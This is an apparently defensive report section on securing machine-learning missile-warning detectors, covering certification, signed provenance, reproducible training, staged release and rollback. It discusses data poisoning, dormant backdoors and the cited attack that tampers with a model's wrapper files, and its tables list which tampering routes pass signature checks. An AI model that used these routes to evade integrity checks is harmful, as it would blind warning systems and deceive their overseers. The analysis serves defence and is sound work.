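The manual has a rule for combining navigation instruments but none for combining infrared and radar warnings. A component that supplies navigation data normally needs an independent evaluation, but it may not if the weapon system combines at least two independent sources that rely on different phenomena, such as an inertial navigation system and a radar. The program that combines them would then most likely need an NSCCA, the strictest kind of examination.

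This closely resembles the dual-phenomenology rule for confirming an attack. By analogy, the Air Force could examine the infrared and radar detectors less strictly and concentrate on the software that combines their outputs. That would be convenient, because the detectors are the parts engineers most need to retrain. The combining software could be a few lines of hand-written logic that rarely change and any examiner can read.

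The rule for combining the detectors' reports affects how many attacks the system misses. Suppose each of two detectors independently misses 10 per cent of attacks. If both must report a missile, the system misses 19 per cent. If either is enough, it misses 1 per cent but raises more false alarms. When both must agree, an attacker who corrupts only one detector can block an automatic alert but can't create a false one. When either is enough, that attacker can create a false alert but can't block a real one.

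The analogy holds only if the two detectors are truly independent. An infrared detector and a radar detector use different physics, but the same contractor might train both on the same launches and build them with the same compiler. If that compiler were corrupt, it could defeat both. Examiners would have to check the two detectors' histories for shared data, tools and staff before allowing a lighter review. Timing is another weakness, because radar usually detects a missile later than infrared satellites do, and until then there is no radar result to combine with the infrared one.

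A learned model that combines the sensors would lose most of the advantage. If the military used the data-fusing AI that the Defense Innovation Unit has requested for nuclear warning, it would be putting a model that nobody can audit where the navigation rule requires the strictest examination. A safer design would use a learned model for each sensor and simple written rules to combine their outputs.

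### Whether to extend the rules to warning

The first reason to extend the rules is the harm that a bad warning could do. Hayes reports that Strategic Command's instruction describes strategic missile warning as having "little room for error". If the software that carries a launch order is searched for sabotage, it would be odd not to search the software whose warning might lead a president to give that order. The Air Force already treats some false information as a surety problem, because the NSCCA for missile software checks for erroneous status displays that could degrade surety. Independent verification is also normal outside the military. US and European aviation authorities use it, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires it for nuclear power plant software.

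Cost and delay are the main objections. If missile software fails certification, the command must allow for the time and cost of another NSCCA after the developer corrects the software. Any change that alters a certified item's certification status returns the item to the first of four phases. A companion manual for weapon systems exempts existing systems from modification solely to meet newer criteria (Department of the Air Force, 2023). But the exemption ends when engineers modify a system, and each retraining modifies the detector.

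A simple calculation shows when the delay would do more harm than good. If operators install a new model every $T$ months, and each model is already $D$ months old when they install it, the average age of the model in use is

$$D + \frac{T}{2}.$$

A deployed model is on average about 0.75 months out of date with monthly updates and a week of testing, and 12 months out of date with yearly updates and a six-month examination. If drift raises the miss rate by 0.5 percentage points a month, the slower schedule adds about 5.6 points to the average miss rate.

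Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model in use has a backdoor that hides every missile, and that a full examination would catch nine in ten such backdoors. The examination lowers the expected miss rate by 0.9 points, much less than the delay adds. If drift were ten times slower, the delay would add only 0.56 points and the examination would be worthwhile. These figures are invented, but they show that whether to do the examination depends on the speed of drift, which operators can measure.

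Averages also understate the danger of sabotage. A detector that misses 6 per cent of missiles would still report enough of a large salvo to warn of an attack, but a working backdoor could hide the whole salvo. Drift can also hide a whole salvo if the attacker uses a new type of missile that the detector has not learned to recognise, so operators need to measure drift separately for each missile type.

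Another objection is that the same infrastructure serves different users. Hayes explains that regional commanders, who may have very little time to react to short-range missiles, have chosen to accept more false reports in exchange for speed. A long certification process designed for strategic warning could keep them from getting improvements they need. The Air Force could avoid this by certifying only the version of the model that feeds strategic warning, but it would then have to maintain two versions.

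Running full NSCCA on every retrained model seems hard to justify, but exempting warning detectors altogether would probably be worse. The Air Force could apply it in full to the parts that change slowly, which are the preprocessing code, the training program, the combining logic and the software that runs the model. The same independent group would examine each new set of weights more briefly, running secret tests, comparing the model with an older trusted one and reporting suspected sabotage directly.

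The manual has a partial precedent for this. If a weapon system uses continuous delivery for its non-critical software, regression tests must run automatically on every release. The programme office should add resources to speed up these tests rather than cut any to meet a deadline. The Safety Center can also demand a full examination of the critical software after enough small changes have accumulated elsewhere. That power would be valuable against gradual poisoning of a learned detector.

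### The rewrite that began in 2025

The Air Force has been rewriting its manual on nuclear safety design criteria. According to Segura, in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*, the Safety Center hosted more than 80 experts from the Air Force, industry and other parts of government for a three-day conference. According to a U.S. Air Force photo caption, *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria*, the meeting took place in June 2025 and publication was expected later that year.

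There is no public sign that the new edition has been issued. In July 2026 the Air Force's publications site still carried the 2020 edition with its August 2022 amendments. Other official documents don't show whether it has been issued. The missile force's April 2026 procedures cite the manual without a date, and the certification rules, amended in March 2026, still list the 2012 edition under its old title.

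It is therefore unclear what the rewrite changes. Segura reports that the rewrite is meant to give acquisition programmes more flexibility and to keep up with emerging technology and cyber requirements. Colonel Andrew Lazar, head of the Weapons Safety Division, told participants that the division wanted to help them meet the standards "without slowing you down". The announcement does not mention machine learning or missile warning.

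## Signatures, provenance records and rebuilding the model

The Air Force's examiners rebuild a program and compare it with the delivered version bit for bit. To do the same for a learned detector, they need to know exactly which data, code and settings produced it, and they need evidence that nobody changed the files along the way. Cryptographic records can supply both, but they can't show that a file was good when someone signed it. Poisoned data can therefore reach the operational computer with every signature valid.

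### Hashes and signatures

A hash function $H$ reduces a file of any size to a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits long. Finding another file with the same 256-bit hash as a given one would take about $2^{256}$ attempts. An insider who creates both files, a clean version for the testers and a corrupt one to swap in later, has an easier problem because any matching pair will do. With a modern function, that still takes about $2^{128}$ attempts, which is far too many to be feasible. Researchers have found such pairs for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, so a long-lived archive shouldn't rely on them.

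A hash can show that two files match, but not who made them. For that, a signer keeps a private key $k$ and publishes a matching public key $K$. Signing a file $m$ produces

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}(k, H(m)).$$

Anyone who has $m$, $\sigma$ and $K$ can check that the holder of $k$ signed exactly this file. To rely on the result, the checker also needs good reason to believe that $K$ belongs to the right person.

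Small models can be hashed quickly. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that a language model with 1.6 billion parameters takes up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor, and that a version built for graphics processors is up to 269 times faster. Even at the ordinary processor's rate, the 14,301-weight network from the discussion of nuclear surety would take less than a millisecond. A warning system could therefore check its detector before scoring each track, which would expose a change made after installation.

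Gan and Ghodsi also describe the Merkle tree, in which a program hashes each item separately and then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. At the Space Force's rate, ten years of tracks would total 780,000, and a tree built on them would have 20 levels of pairing. An auditor could use about 20 hashes to confirm that a particular recording was in the training set, without seeing any of the others.

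Some warning records will have to stay trustworthy for decades. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends signatures that would resist a quantum computer. Such a computer could break many common signatures, including ECDSA, which Gan and Ghodsi give as an example of one that signing tools use.

### What each tool establishes

Software engineers have built several tools that use signatures. Most produce or check attestations, which are signed statements that someone carried out a given step in a given way. An artifact's attestations together make up its provenance, the record of which data, code, tools and people produced it.

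| Tool | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SLSA | Which build system made a file, and from what source | Whether the source was good |
| in-toto | That authorised people carried out the required steps | Whether they did them well |
| Sigstore | Which identity signed a file, and when | Whether the signer was honest |
| OpenSSF model signing | That a model's files are the ones the signer saw | Anything the signer left out |
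| Bill of materials | Which components the maker says are inside | Whether the list is complete and the components are safe |
| The Update Framework | That an update is authorised and current | Whether the authorised update is any good |

Version 1.2 of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), released in November 2025, has one track for building software and another for managing source code. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) describes SLSA as a single series of four levels, but version 1.0 replaced that scheme in 2023. At the third and highest build level, the build system keeps its signing key out of reach of the job it is running. When that job is training a model, this prevents an engineer who controls the training script from using the key to sign a false record of what the script did. The top source level requires two people to review each change.

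With in-toto, the project's owner signs a layout that lists the expected steps and who may perform each one. The verifier compares the attestations with the layout, so it can detect both missing and forged tests. SLSA provenance uses in-toto's attestation format, which identifies each file by its hash.

With Sigstore, signers don't have to guard a signing key for years. A signer logs in with an existing account, receives a certificate that expires within minutes, and signs, and a public log records the event. A secret programme would probably not want a public record of when it updates its warning detector, so it would need a private version of the service or its own keys. The model-signing tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, works with either option. The tool, which reached version 1.0 in April 2025, hashes the files in a model's folder and signs the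 resulting list, so one signature covers the weights and everything stored beside them.

A software bill of materials is an inventory of components. AI versions, such as those in the CycloneDX and SPDX formats, can also list datasets and the models from which a new one was trained. The inventory doesn't show whether a dataset is poisoned, but once someone discovers a bad component, operators can look up who has it.

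The Update Framework deals with an attack that ordinary signatures miss. An old release still carries a valid signature, so someone who controls the delivery system could offer a version with a known weakness, or quietly withhold new ones. The framework divides authority among four roles:

- The root role decides which keys the other roles may use.
- The targets role lists the hashes of approved files.
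- The snapshot role fixes which lists belong together.
- The timestamp role signs at short intervals to show that the snapshot is the latest.

Each signed list expires, and each role can require several signatures. Suppose five officials hold keys and an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of stealing each one, independently. If any one key can approve a release, the attacker has a 4.9 per cent chance of being able to approve one. If approval takes three keys, the chance is about 1 in 100,000. Keeping all five keys on the same model of device would undo much of that advantage, because the thefts would no longer be independent.

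On an isolated network, staff have to carry in fresh timestamps. If the timestamps arrive late, the installer should refuse new updates but leave the current detector running, so that an expired timestamp doesn't interrupt missile warning. Going back to an older model requires a newly signed list, because the framework would otherwise treat the older version as an attack.

McCann points out that none of these tools proves which package repository supplied a file. The false PyTorch component exploited this kind of confusion about a file's source. McCann, who works for a company called Mashin, presents his own remedy, in which the repository adds a second signature. An isolated network with a single internal repository needs this less.

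### One update from snapshot to installation

Suppose an organisation retrains its warning detector once a month. In each attestation, the signer names the step, the hashes of what went in, the hashes of what came out, and the hashes of the tools:

1. The archive's custodian freezes a snapshot of the recordings, with the firmware and calibration versions behind each one, and signs its hash.
2. Two analysts sign the labels for that snapshot.
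3. The training server signs a statement naming the snapshot, labels, code, settings and random seeds, and the weights they produced.
4. The packaging server names those weights, the compiler, the preprocessing code and the threshold, and signs the finished bundle.
5. Independent testers sign their results for that bundle.
6. Two officials approve the release and add it to the signed list of current versions.
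7. The installer checks every earlier attestation, installs the bundle and signs the hash of what is now on the operational computer.

The chain is intact if each step's output has the same hash as the next step's input. If someone replaces the weights between steps 3 and 4, the packaging record will list an input file that no training record lists as an output, and the installer will reject the bundle.

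An attacker can still get through by making every record true.

| Attack | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the weights after the tests | Breaks the chain | The installed hash differs from the tested one |
| Changing a label after the analysts sign | Breaks the chain | The training record names different labels |
| Skipping a required test | Breaks the chain | The layout calls for an attestation that is missing |
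| Reinstalling an old, weak release | Breaks the chain only if the installer checks for currency | The old signatures are still valid |
| Stealing a signing key | Passes at that step | The forged attestation looks genuine |
| Corrupting a compiler before it enters the record | Passes | The record accurately names the corrupt compiler |
| Releasing the worst of 20 candidate models | Passes | Every statement about that candidate is true |
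| Labelling a real launch "false" from the start | Passes | The analysts signed the wrong label |
| Flying missiles to mislead the detector | Passes | The recording is genuine |

Data poisoned before it is first recorded is the hardest case, because the first signature then covers the poisoned version. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance from cyber agencies in eight countries, warns that hashes and signatures check data only against the published source, so they miss any change made before publication. The NSA advises recipients to verify a dataset "as much as possible" before accepting it, and to sign it on arrival.

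Having the sensor sign each recording would narrow the gap, because any change made to the data on the way to the archive could then be detected. But a signature can't reveal a bad calibration table or a misleading missile test.

The chain is still useful after such an attack. If intelligence analysts later conclude that a state staged a launch, operators can use the chain to find every snapshot that contains the recording and every model trained on those snapshots. Without these records, they would have to suspect every model trained since the launch.

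### Files outside the signature

A signature protects only the files that the signer includes. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) left the weights of language models and vision-language models intact and changed only two accompanying text files. One was a wrapper script that prepares the input and formats the output, and the other held the wrapper's settings. The changes made the system alter its answers in harmless ways, such as adding a banner.

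In the main test of five models, the alteration succeeded 91 to 100 per cent of the time with no defence, and 75 to 82 per cent of the time when the other files were signed but those two were not. The drop is hard to interpret, since signing one file should have no effect on another. Arif and colleagues attribute rates below 100 per cent to the way outputs were displayed, parsed or filtered, and report that the tampering always activated. They argue from how signatures work that signing the whole bundle would block the attack, and this is sound as long as the attacker can't sign.

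A warning detector has similar files, which hold its preprocessing code, calibration table and threshold. If someone raised the threshold from 0.001 to 0.5, the signed weights would be unchanged, but the detector would ignore every track to which it assigned less than a 50% probability of being a missile. Signing a whole folder is safer than signing a list of important files, because nobody has to judge in advance which ones matter.

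### Making training repeatable

Signed records show what the training server reported. To find out whether the report is true, a second team can repeat the training and compare the weights. This works best if training is reproducible, meaning that it yields the same model, bit for bit, when someone repeats it from the same records. Several things have to stay fixed:

- **Data order.** Each training step starts from the weights that the last one left, so the same examples in a different order give a different model.
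- **Random seeds.** A seed is the starting value from which a program generates its random numbers. These set the initial weights, shuffle the data and sometimes vary the examples.
- **Arithmetic.** Parallel processors may add numbers in whatever order the results arrive, which can change the rounded total. Deterministic software fixes the order.
- **Hardware and software.** A different processor, driver or library version may split the same sum in another way.

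Training can amplify tiny differences between runs. If rounding changes one weight by one part in ten million, and the gap grows by 1 per cent at each step, it is nearly as large as the weight after about 1,600 steps. Gaps don't always grow this way, but when they do, a mismatch between two untampered runs looks the same as one caused by tampering.

Deterministic training can be slow. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (2021), Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues tested it on several kinds of graphics processor and found that in the worst case it took 746 per cent longer than ordinary training. The slowdown varied greatly with the processor and the design of the network. They also found that random variation between runs barely affected average accuracy but had a much larger effect on some parts of the data. This is consistent with the earlier example of 20 candidate detectors that all pass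 the official test but differ on one type of missile.

Requiring identical hardware is a burden too, because processors go out of production. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) avoid this requirement in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. The trainer computes with more digits than the model needs, rounds the results at set points, and records the direction of rounding in close cases so that the checker can round the same way. They reproduced models exactly across three types of NVIDIA graphics processor. The largest model they reproduced was a language model with 117 million parameters.

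### Why a small detector is easier to rebuild

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each example on each pass through the data. For the 14,301-weight network, 100 passes through 780,000 tracks would take about 6.7 trillion operations. A single processor core running at a modest ten billion operations a second would finish in about 11 minutes. Training the 13-billion-parameter model in the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues took about three billion times as much computation.

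Engineers working at the smaller scale can accept slower training. Using one core that adds numbers in a fixed order avoids the main source of variation, and the second team can routinely rebuild every release. If each version starts from the previous one, the team must also rebuild all the earlier ones, but 120 monthly runs of 11 minutes would take only 22 hours. A detector that reads raw satellite images would be larger, perhaps tens of millions of weights, but still within the range of sizes that Srivastava and colleagues reproduced.

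Access is likely to be the harder part. The second team needs the complete archive, including classified recordings, and the exact output of any simulator. It also needs the old software, and a record that names a library version doesn't help if nobody kept a copy of that version.

As with repeated compression, if both teams used the same corrupt tool, they would produce matching corrupt models. This may be avoidable for a small detector. If engineers train it in whole numbers, the order of addition no longer affects the sums, so two independently written training programs should produce identical models. The second team could then use different tools and still compare every bit.

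A rebuild with the recorded seed also can't reveal that someone chose the seed from 20 candidates. The examiners can prevent this by supplying a random number $r$ after the developer has committed to the data and code, and requiring

$$\text{seed} = H(h_{\text{data}} \,\|\, h_{\text{code}} \,\|\, r),$$

where $h_{\text{data}}$ and $h_{\text{code}}$ are the hashes of the two and $\|$ means joining them end to end. The developer then gets one candidate. If it fails its tests, a second attempt needs a new $r$ and leaves a record.

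None of this removes poison from the data. If 13 misleading launches are in the snapshot, the second team will train on the same 13 and produce an identical model with the same weakness. An investigator could conclude from the exact match that the corruption came from the recorded inputs and not from tampering with the training run, but an approving officer would still not know whether the model is safe to install.

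### Proofs of training

A proof of training is meant to let a checker verify that a model came from particular data and a particular procedure without repeating the whole run. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) has the trainer save the weights at intervals, along with the data used between them. The checker repeats the training for some of these intervals and accepts the proof if the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones.

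Fang, Jia and colleagues, who included several of the original inventors, showed in *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023) that an attacker could exploit the allowance for small differences to forge such proofs with little computation. They concluded that making the method provably secure would require a better understanding of how neural networks train. Checking only some intervals is also risky, because a checker who repeats 10 of 100 intervals at random has a 10 per cent chance of reaching the one that an attacker altered.

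Cryptographic proofs don't have this weakness. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents a system in which the trainer proves that every step followed the rules, without revealing anything about the data to the checker. For an image classifier with 10 million parameters, checking the proof took 130 milliseconds, regardless of the number of training steps. Producing it took about 15 minutes per step, with only 16 images in each step. At that rate, the proof for a run of 10,000 steps would take about 104 days to produce.

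A smaller model would take much less time. If the time fell in proportion to the number of weights, the 14,301-weight network would need about 1.3 seconds a step, or about three and a half hours for 10,000 steps. This is a rough estimate, because some of the work doesn't shrink with the model. That is feasible, but retraining the same network takes minutes and needs no new cryptography.

Proofs make more sense when the checker isn't allowed to see the data. A contractor could prove to a government that it had used the agreed training program without handing over a proprietary simulator, or one ally could prove this to another without sharing its recordings. For a warning detector trained and checked inside one government, independent retraining is the better choice. Like a rebuild, a proof doesn't detect poisoned data, since a model trained faithfully on that data still gets a valid proof.

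### What governments ask for

The NSA released its data-security guidance on 22 May 2025 with two other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain (NSA, 2025). The agencies ask owners of national security systems, defence contractors and others to sign the original data, have each person who changes the data sign the revision, and keep the history in a signed ledger that allows additions but not deletions. They also suggest that buyers require data and model suppliers to certify that their products contain no known compromised data, though a supplier could honestly certify a poisoned dataset if nobody had found the poison.

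In their March 2026 supply-chain guidance, NCSC-NZ and its partners ask organisations to keep bills of materials for AI and a registry of model versions that have passed verification and testing. They also recommend reproducible builds, in which the developer supplies the components and instructions, and the user builds the model and compares its hash with the developer's. They don't discuss how hard it is to make training repeatable.

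Their suggestion to compress a model or train it further needs care. They write that this can disrupt hidden malware and reduce some poisoning, but in the compression experiments described earlier, compression activated dormant backdoors. Either treatment also changes the model's hash, so it has to come before the final tests.

Both documents are advisory, but Congress set requirements in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) orders a department-wide security policy for AI that covers model tampering and supply-chain attacks, among other threats. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) orders a security framework that will bind contractors. The material they must protect includes weights, source code, training data and the software used to evaluate a model, which is nearly everything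 needed to rebuild one.

The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists data poisoning among the risks that section 1512 must address. The act's explicit mention of data poisoning, however, is in section 1513, along with insider threats and counterfeit parts. The difference matters because only section 1512 has a deadline for its main product.

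| Requirement | Deadline | Public status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1512 policy | 16 June 2026 | Deadline passed; unclear whether any published document fulfils it |
| Section 1512 report to Congress | 31 August 2026 | Deadline passed; no public sign of delivery |
| Section 1513 status update to Congress | 16 June 2026 | Deadline passed; no public sign of delivery |
| Section 1513 framework and contract rules | None | No public sign of either |

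*CMMC for AI?*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, confirms that section 1513 has no implementation deadline. *Binders won't stop bullets*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, noted that the date for the status update had passed. Another opinion article in the same publication, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, said three weeks before the end of August that the section 1512 report was still due. The department may have sent either the update or the report to the committees privately.

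The framework may also be slow to arrive because Congress wants it to build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the programme for checking contractors' computer security. On 13 July 2026 the Department of War (the Defense Department) suspended the programme's second phase and began a review, though contractors must still assess themselves. Section 1513 gives priority to the "most highly capable" AI systems, which could leave out a small track classifier. But it also requires protection in proportion to the harm that tampering could do, which should put a warning detector near the top.

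The Pentagon published a security guide for AI (DoD, 2025) in July 2025, five months before the act. Its newer instruction on software, *DoWI 8430.01* (Department of War, 2026), took effect on 8 September 2026. It requires machine-readable evidence of what all software on the department's networks contains and how it was built, with a bill of materials, provenance and attestations. Officials assessing outside software must consider whether it has signed releases and supports reproducible builds.

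Parts of the instruction conflict with nuclear practice. It encourages frequent, automated delivery, which the Air Force bans for nuclear-critical software. It also directs officials to accept one another's standard evidence to avoid repeating assessments, whereas the Air Force's strictest examination depends on outsiders repeating the work with secret tests.

The Pentagon instruction's rules on AI mainly cover tools that help write software. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that a person must approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions, which would apply to an agent that edits a detector's training code. The instruction also requires a record of the models and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". A strict reader could conclude that this covers the AI tool that wrote the training program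 but not the missile tracks used to train the detector. A contractor could then supply complete provenance for the software but only record the weights from the finished file onward, leaving out everything a second team would need to rebuild them.

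## Releasing, cross-checking and withdrawing an update

A new detector may be compromised or wrong even if its records are complete and its tests found no problems. Operators can limit the harm by giving it authority gradually and keeping the old version ready to take over. Public accounts don't describe how the US warning system introduces learned software, so the most useful evidence comes from an old accident at NORAD and a recent failure in commercial software.

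### Running the new model beside the old one

In parallel running, the new model scores the same live tracks as the old one, but only the old model's results reach the operators. Software logs every disagreement, and analysts work out later which model was right.

Running the old and new models on the same data reveals extra false alarms much sooner than extra misses. Suppose the old model lets through 20 per cent of false tracks, or about 1,300 of the Space Force's 6,500 tracks a month. If the new model lets through 22 per cent, the 130 extra tracks would stand out within a month, because both models process the same fires and clouds. Suppose the new model also misses one in ten of the launches that the old one detects. With about five launches a month, the chance of seeing at least one such miss is 41 per cent after a month and about 96 per cent after six.

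Parallel running also catches practical faults, such as a mismatched calibration table or a model too slow for live traffic. Operators may most need an update after a change of sensors, but parallel running is least useful then because the old model may be unable to read the new data and so produce no output for comparison.

A backdoor causes no disagreement until its trigger appears. A six-month trial covers 39,000 tracks, so it has about a 4 per cent chance of including a trigger that appears in one in a million tracks. An attacker who controls the trigger can wait until the trial ends.

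The old model should keep running after the new one takes over, so that if a trigger makes the new model reject real missiles, the old one could still report them. The display could show any track that either model accepts. If each model lets through 20 per cent of false tracks, operators would see between 20 and 40 per cent of them, depending on how much the two models' errors overlap. This check is weaker if engineers made the new model by training the old one further, or trained both on the same poisoned archive.

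### Keeping tests away from live displays

Parallel running feeds live data to a model that is not yet trusted, so engineers have to keep its output away from the officers who assess attacks. In 1979, test output that got through caused a false alert.

In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979) explained to President Carter that a test attack scenario had entered NORAD's live warning display on 9 November. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. According to the National Security Archive, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, but the president was not aboard.

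Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within a minute, because they received some sensor data that didn't pass through NORAD's computers. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, wrote that officers dismissed the warning in under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. Either figure is a large part of the time available for warning and decision, which is at most 25 minutes.

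Investigators never found the exact cause of the failure. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that they could not reproduce it after four months of work, and that it might have been human error, computer error or both.

Brown told Carter that a new rule had "eliminated" the possibility of a recurrence. Staff could no longer connect the test computer to the main system without first coordinating with everyone concerned and warning them. But test data entered the live system as real twice more, on 5 and 6 March 1980, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March, a radar's computer classified a simulated target as real. On 6 March, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. No forces reacted to either event. Advance coordination did not prevent the second error, but it helped to contain it, because participants had 72 hours' notice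 and an open voice line and so recognised the error immediately.

NORAD also moved software testing off the live system. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981) describes a $16 million facility in Colorado Springs that was functionally equivalent to the live system, so engineers could test new software under heavy load without risking a false alert. According to Hart and Goldwater, the facility was physically and electrically separate from the command post and began work on 29 September 1980. Because the circuits were separate, a wrongly set switch in the test facility could not send test data to the live display.

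Some exercises still have to use operational equipment. Smith's *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality* describes a unit created in 1980 that reconfigures warning systems so that radars and command centres can take part safely. The unit sets up about 150 tests and exercises a year and assigns at least six staff to each. Smith reports no incidents since 1980, which is encouraging, but Smith worked for the public-affairs office of the unit's own wing.

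Developers of a learned detector may have even more test data to keep separate, because they may train it on thousands of simulated attacks. They also need recordings from the live system. A link that physically carries data in only one direction would let a model on trial receive every live track without being able to send anything to the display. The finished model could then enter the live system only through the approved installation process.

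### What a simultaneous release can cost

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to Falcon, its software for detecting attacks on computers. The update crashed an estimated 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all those running Windows, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports that it halted airline services and disrupted health care and government agencies. The cause was an error, and no attacker was involved.

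Falcon consists of a program and files of detection rules, which CrowdStrike updates more quickly than the program. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a type of rule introduced in February 2024 required 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. The rules used in testing and in the first four releases accepted anything as the 21st input, so the program never tried to read it. One of the rules released in July required a particular value for that input, which made the program read past the end of its data and crash Windows. CrowdStrike's checking tool had approved the rule because the tool was also designed for 21 inputs.

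The flaw did no harm for nearly five months, until an input set it off, much as a backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists the earlier successful releases among the reasons the company had trusted the new one, but none of those releases had tested the part that failed.

Some CrowdStrike customers had tried to protect themselves by staying one or two versions behind. That option applied to the program but not to the rule files, which CrowdStrike sent out without a staged release. A warning detector has similar files, including its threshold and calibration tables. If a staged-release policy covers only program code, a bad threshold could still reach every site at once.

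CrowdStrike now releases each new rule to a small group first, then to larger ones, with a waiting period at each step. If the July update had gone first to 1 per cent of the devices that crashed, it would have crashed about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. The waiting period could have been short, because the failure was immediate and obvious.

A warning detector may run at only a few sites, which leaves little room to release an update site by site. Its operators could instead gradually increase the updated model's authority.

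| Stage | What the new model may do | What would halt the release |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | Score tracks for later analysis | It misses launches that the old model catches, or lets through many more false tracks |
| Advice | Show operators its scores, but hide no tracks | It gives low scores to tracks that operators judge to be real |
| One site | Hide tracks at one site while another site runs the old model | The two sites disagree about a launch |
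| Full service | Hide tracks everywhere, unless the old model accepts them | The two models disagree about a launch |

### Withdrawing an update

Operators should decide what would make them withdraw an update before they release it, because afterwards the people who approved it have a reason to explain away bad results. A limit based on the difference between the new and old models works better than a fixed number of false alarms, because false alarms also rise in a bad year for forest fires. A single missed launch should prompt an investigation but needn't trigger an automatic withdrawal, since even a model that nobody has tampered with misses some launches.

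An attacker who knew the limits that trigger automatic withdrawal could also try to make the new model exceed them, so that operators returned to an older version that did not recognise a new missile. A person should therefore confirm any withdrawal unless the new model has stopped working altogether.

CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, but that didn't repair the devices that had already crashed. Staff had to start them in a special mode and delete the faulty file, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices, Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google*. The number of Windows devices running Falcon took ten days to return to about 99 per cent of its earlier level.

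A fallback version of a warning detector should be able to start without any help from the failed version. Operators could keep it in read-only storage at each site, with its matching calibration table and its own copy of the supporting software. Hart and Goldwater describe how NORAD switched to a standby computer after the faulty chip caused its second false alert in June 1980. However, a standby computer that already runs the new release protects only against hardware failure.

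Operators also need to practise switching back to the older version, including signing a new release list that allows it. CrowdStrike has since proposed adding rollback to its own tests.

The previous version may not be safe either. If a corrupt library entered the pipeline nine months before anyone noticed, about as long as the SolarWinds compromise lasted, a team that updates monthly would have to suspect the last nine or ten releases, so it should keep at least one older release. At the invented drift rate used earlier, 0.5 percentage points a month, a year-old fallback would miss about 6 more missiles in every 100 than a current model, but it would still be far better than a detector that an attacker could blind completely.

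A dormant backdoor can pass all these controls. The new model matches the old one on ordinary tracks, works normally at every stage and stays within the limits that would trigger its withdrawal. The fallback helps only once someone has a reason to use it, so during an attack operators would need a separate source of warning that the same attacker had not corrupted.

### Two sensor channels and a shared pipeline

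Suppose a warning system has an infrared channel and a radar channel, each with its own learned detector. An attacker has a 0.01 probability of compromising each channel, independently of the other, and a compromised channel can either report a false attack or hide a real one. The probability is illustrative and not an estimate for any real system.

If both channels must report an attack before the system confirms it, the attacker needs both to create a false alarm:

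$$0.01^2 = 0.0001.$$

To withhold confirmation of a real attack, the attacker needs only one:

$$1 - 0.99^2 = 0.0199.$$

Now add a pipeline that both channels share, such as a common compiler or training server. The attacker has a 0.005 probability of compromising it, which would compromise both channels at once. The two probabilities become

$$0.005 + 0.995 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.0051$$

and

$$1 - 0.995 \times 0.99^2 \approx 0.0248.$$

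If a report from either channel is enough, the probabilities swap places.

| Rule | Outcome | Separate pipelines | With a shared pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must report | Attacker can cause a false alarm | 0.0001 | 0.0051 |
| Both must report | Attacker can withhold confirmation | 0.0199 | 0.0248 |
| Either is enough | Attacker can cause a false alarm | 0.0199 | 0.0248 |
| Either is enough | Attacker can hide an attack | 0.0001 | 0.0051 |

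Under the both-must-report rule, the shared pipeline makes a false alarm about 51 times more likely but raises the chance of withheld confirmation by only a quarter. The pipeline accounts for 98 per cent of the false-alarm risk. Making each channel ten times more secure would hardly change that risk, while halving the chance that the pipeline is compromised would almost halve it. The attacker's chance of compromising the pipeline would have to be about 1 in 10,000 for it to add no more false-alarm risk than the two channels do on their own.

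The two-sensor rule that Saltini and colleagues describe covers automatic alerts, but officers can start assessing a report before a second sensor confirms it. According to Hart and Goldwater, officers held 147 conferences on possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980. Four events went on to a higher-level conference with more senior people. One of these, in October 1979, began when a single radar reported an old rocket body falling out of orbit as a missile.

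A compromised channel that falsely reports an attack can take up senior officers' time even if the other channel shows nothing. Officers who see a convincing infrared track may also take a real attack seriously even if a compromised radar channel shows nothing. The calculation applies to automatic confirmation, but people can make the final outcome better or worse.

### What independence requires

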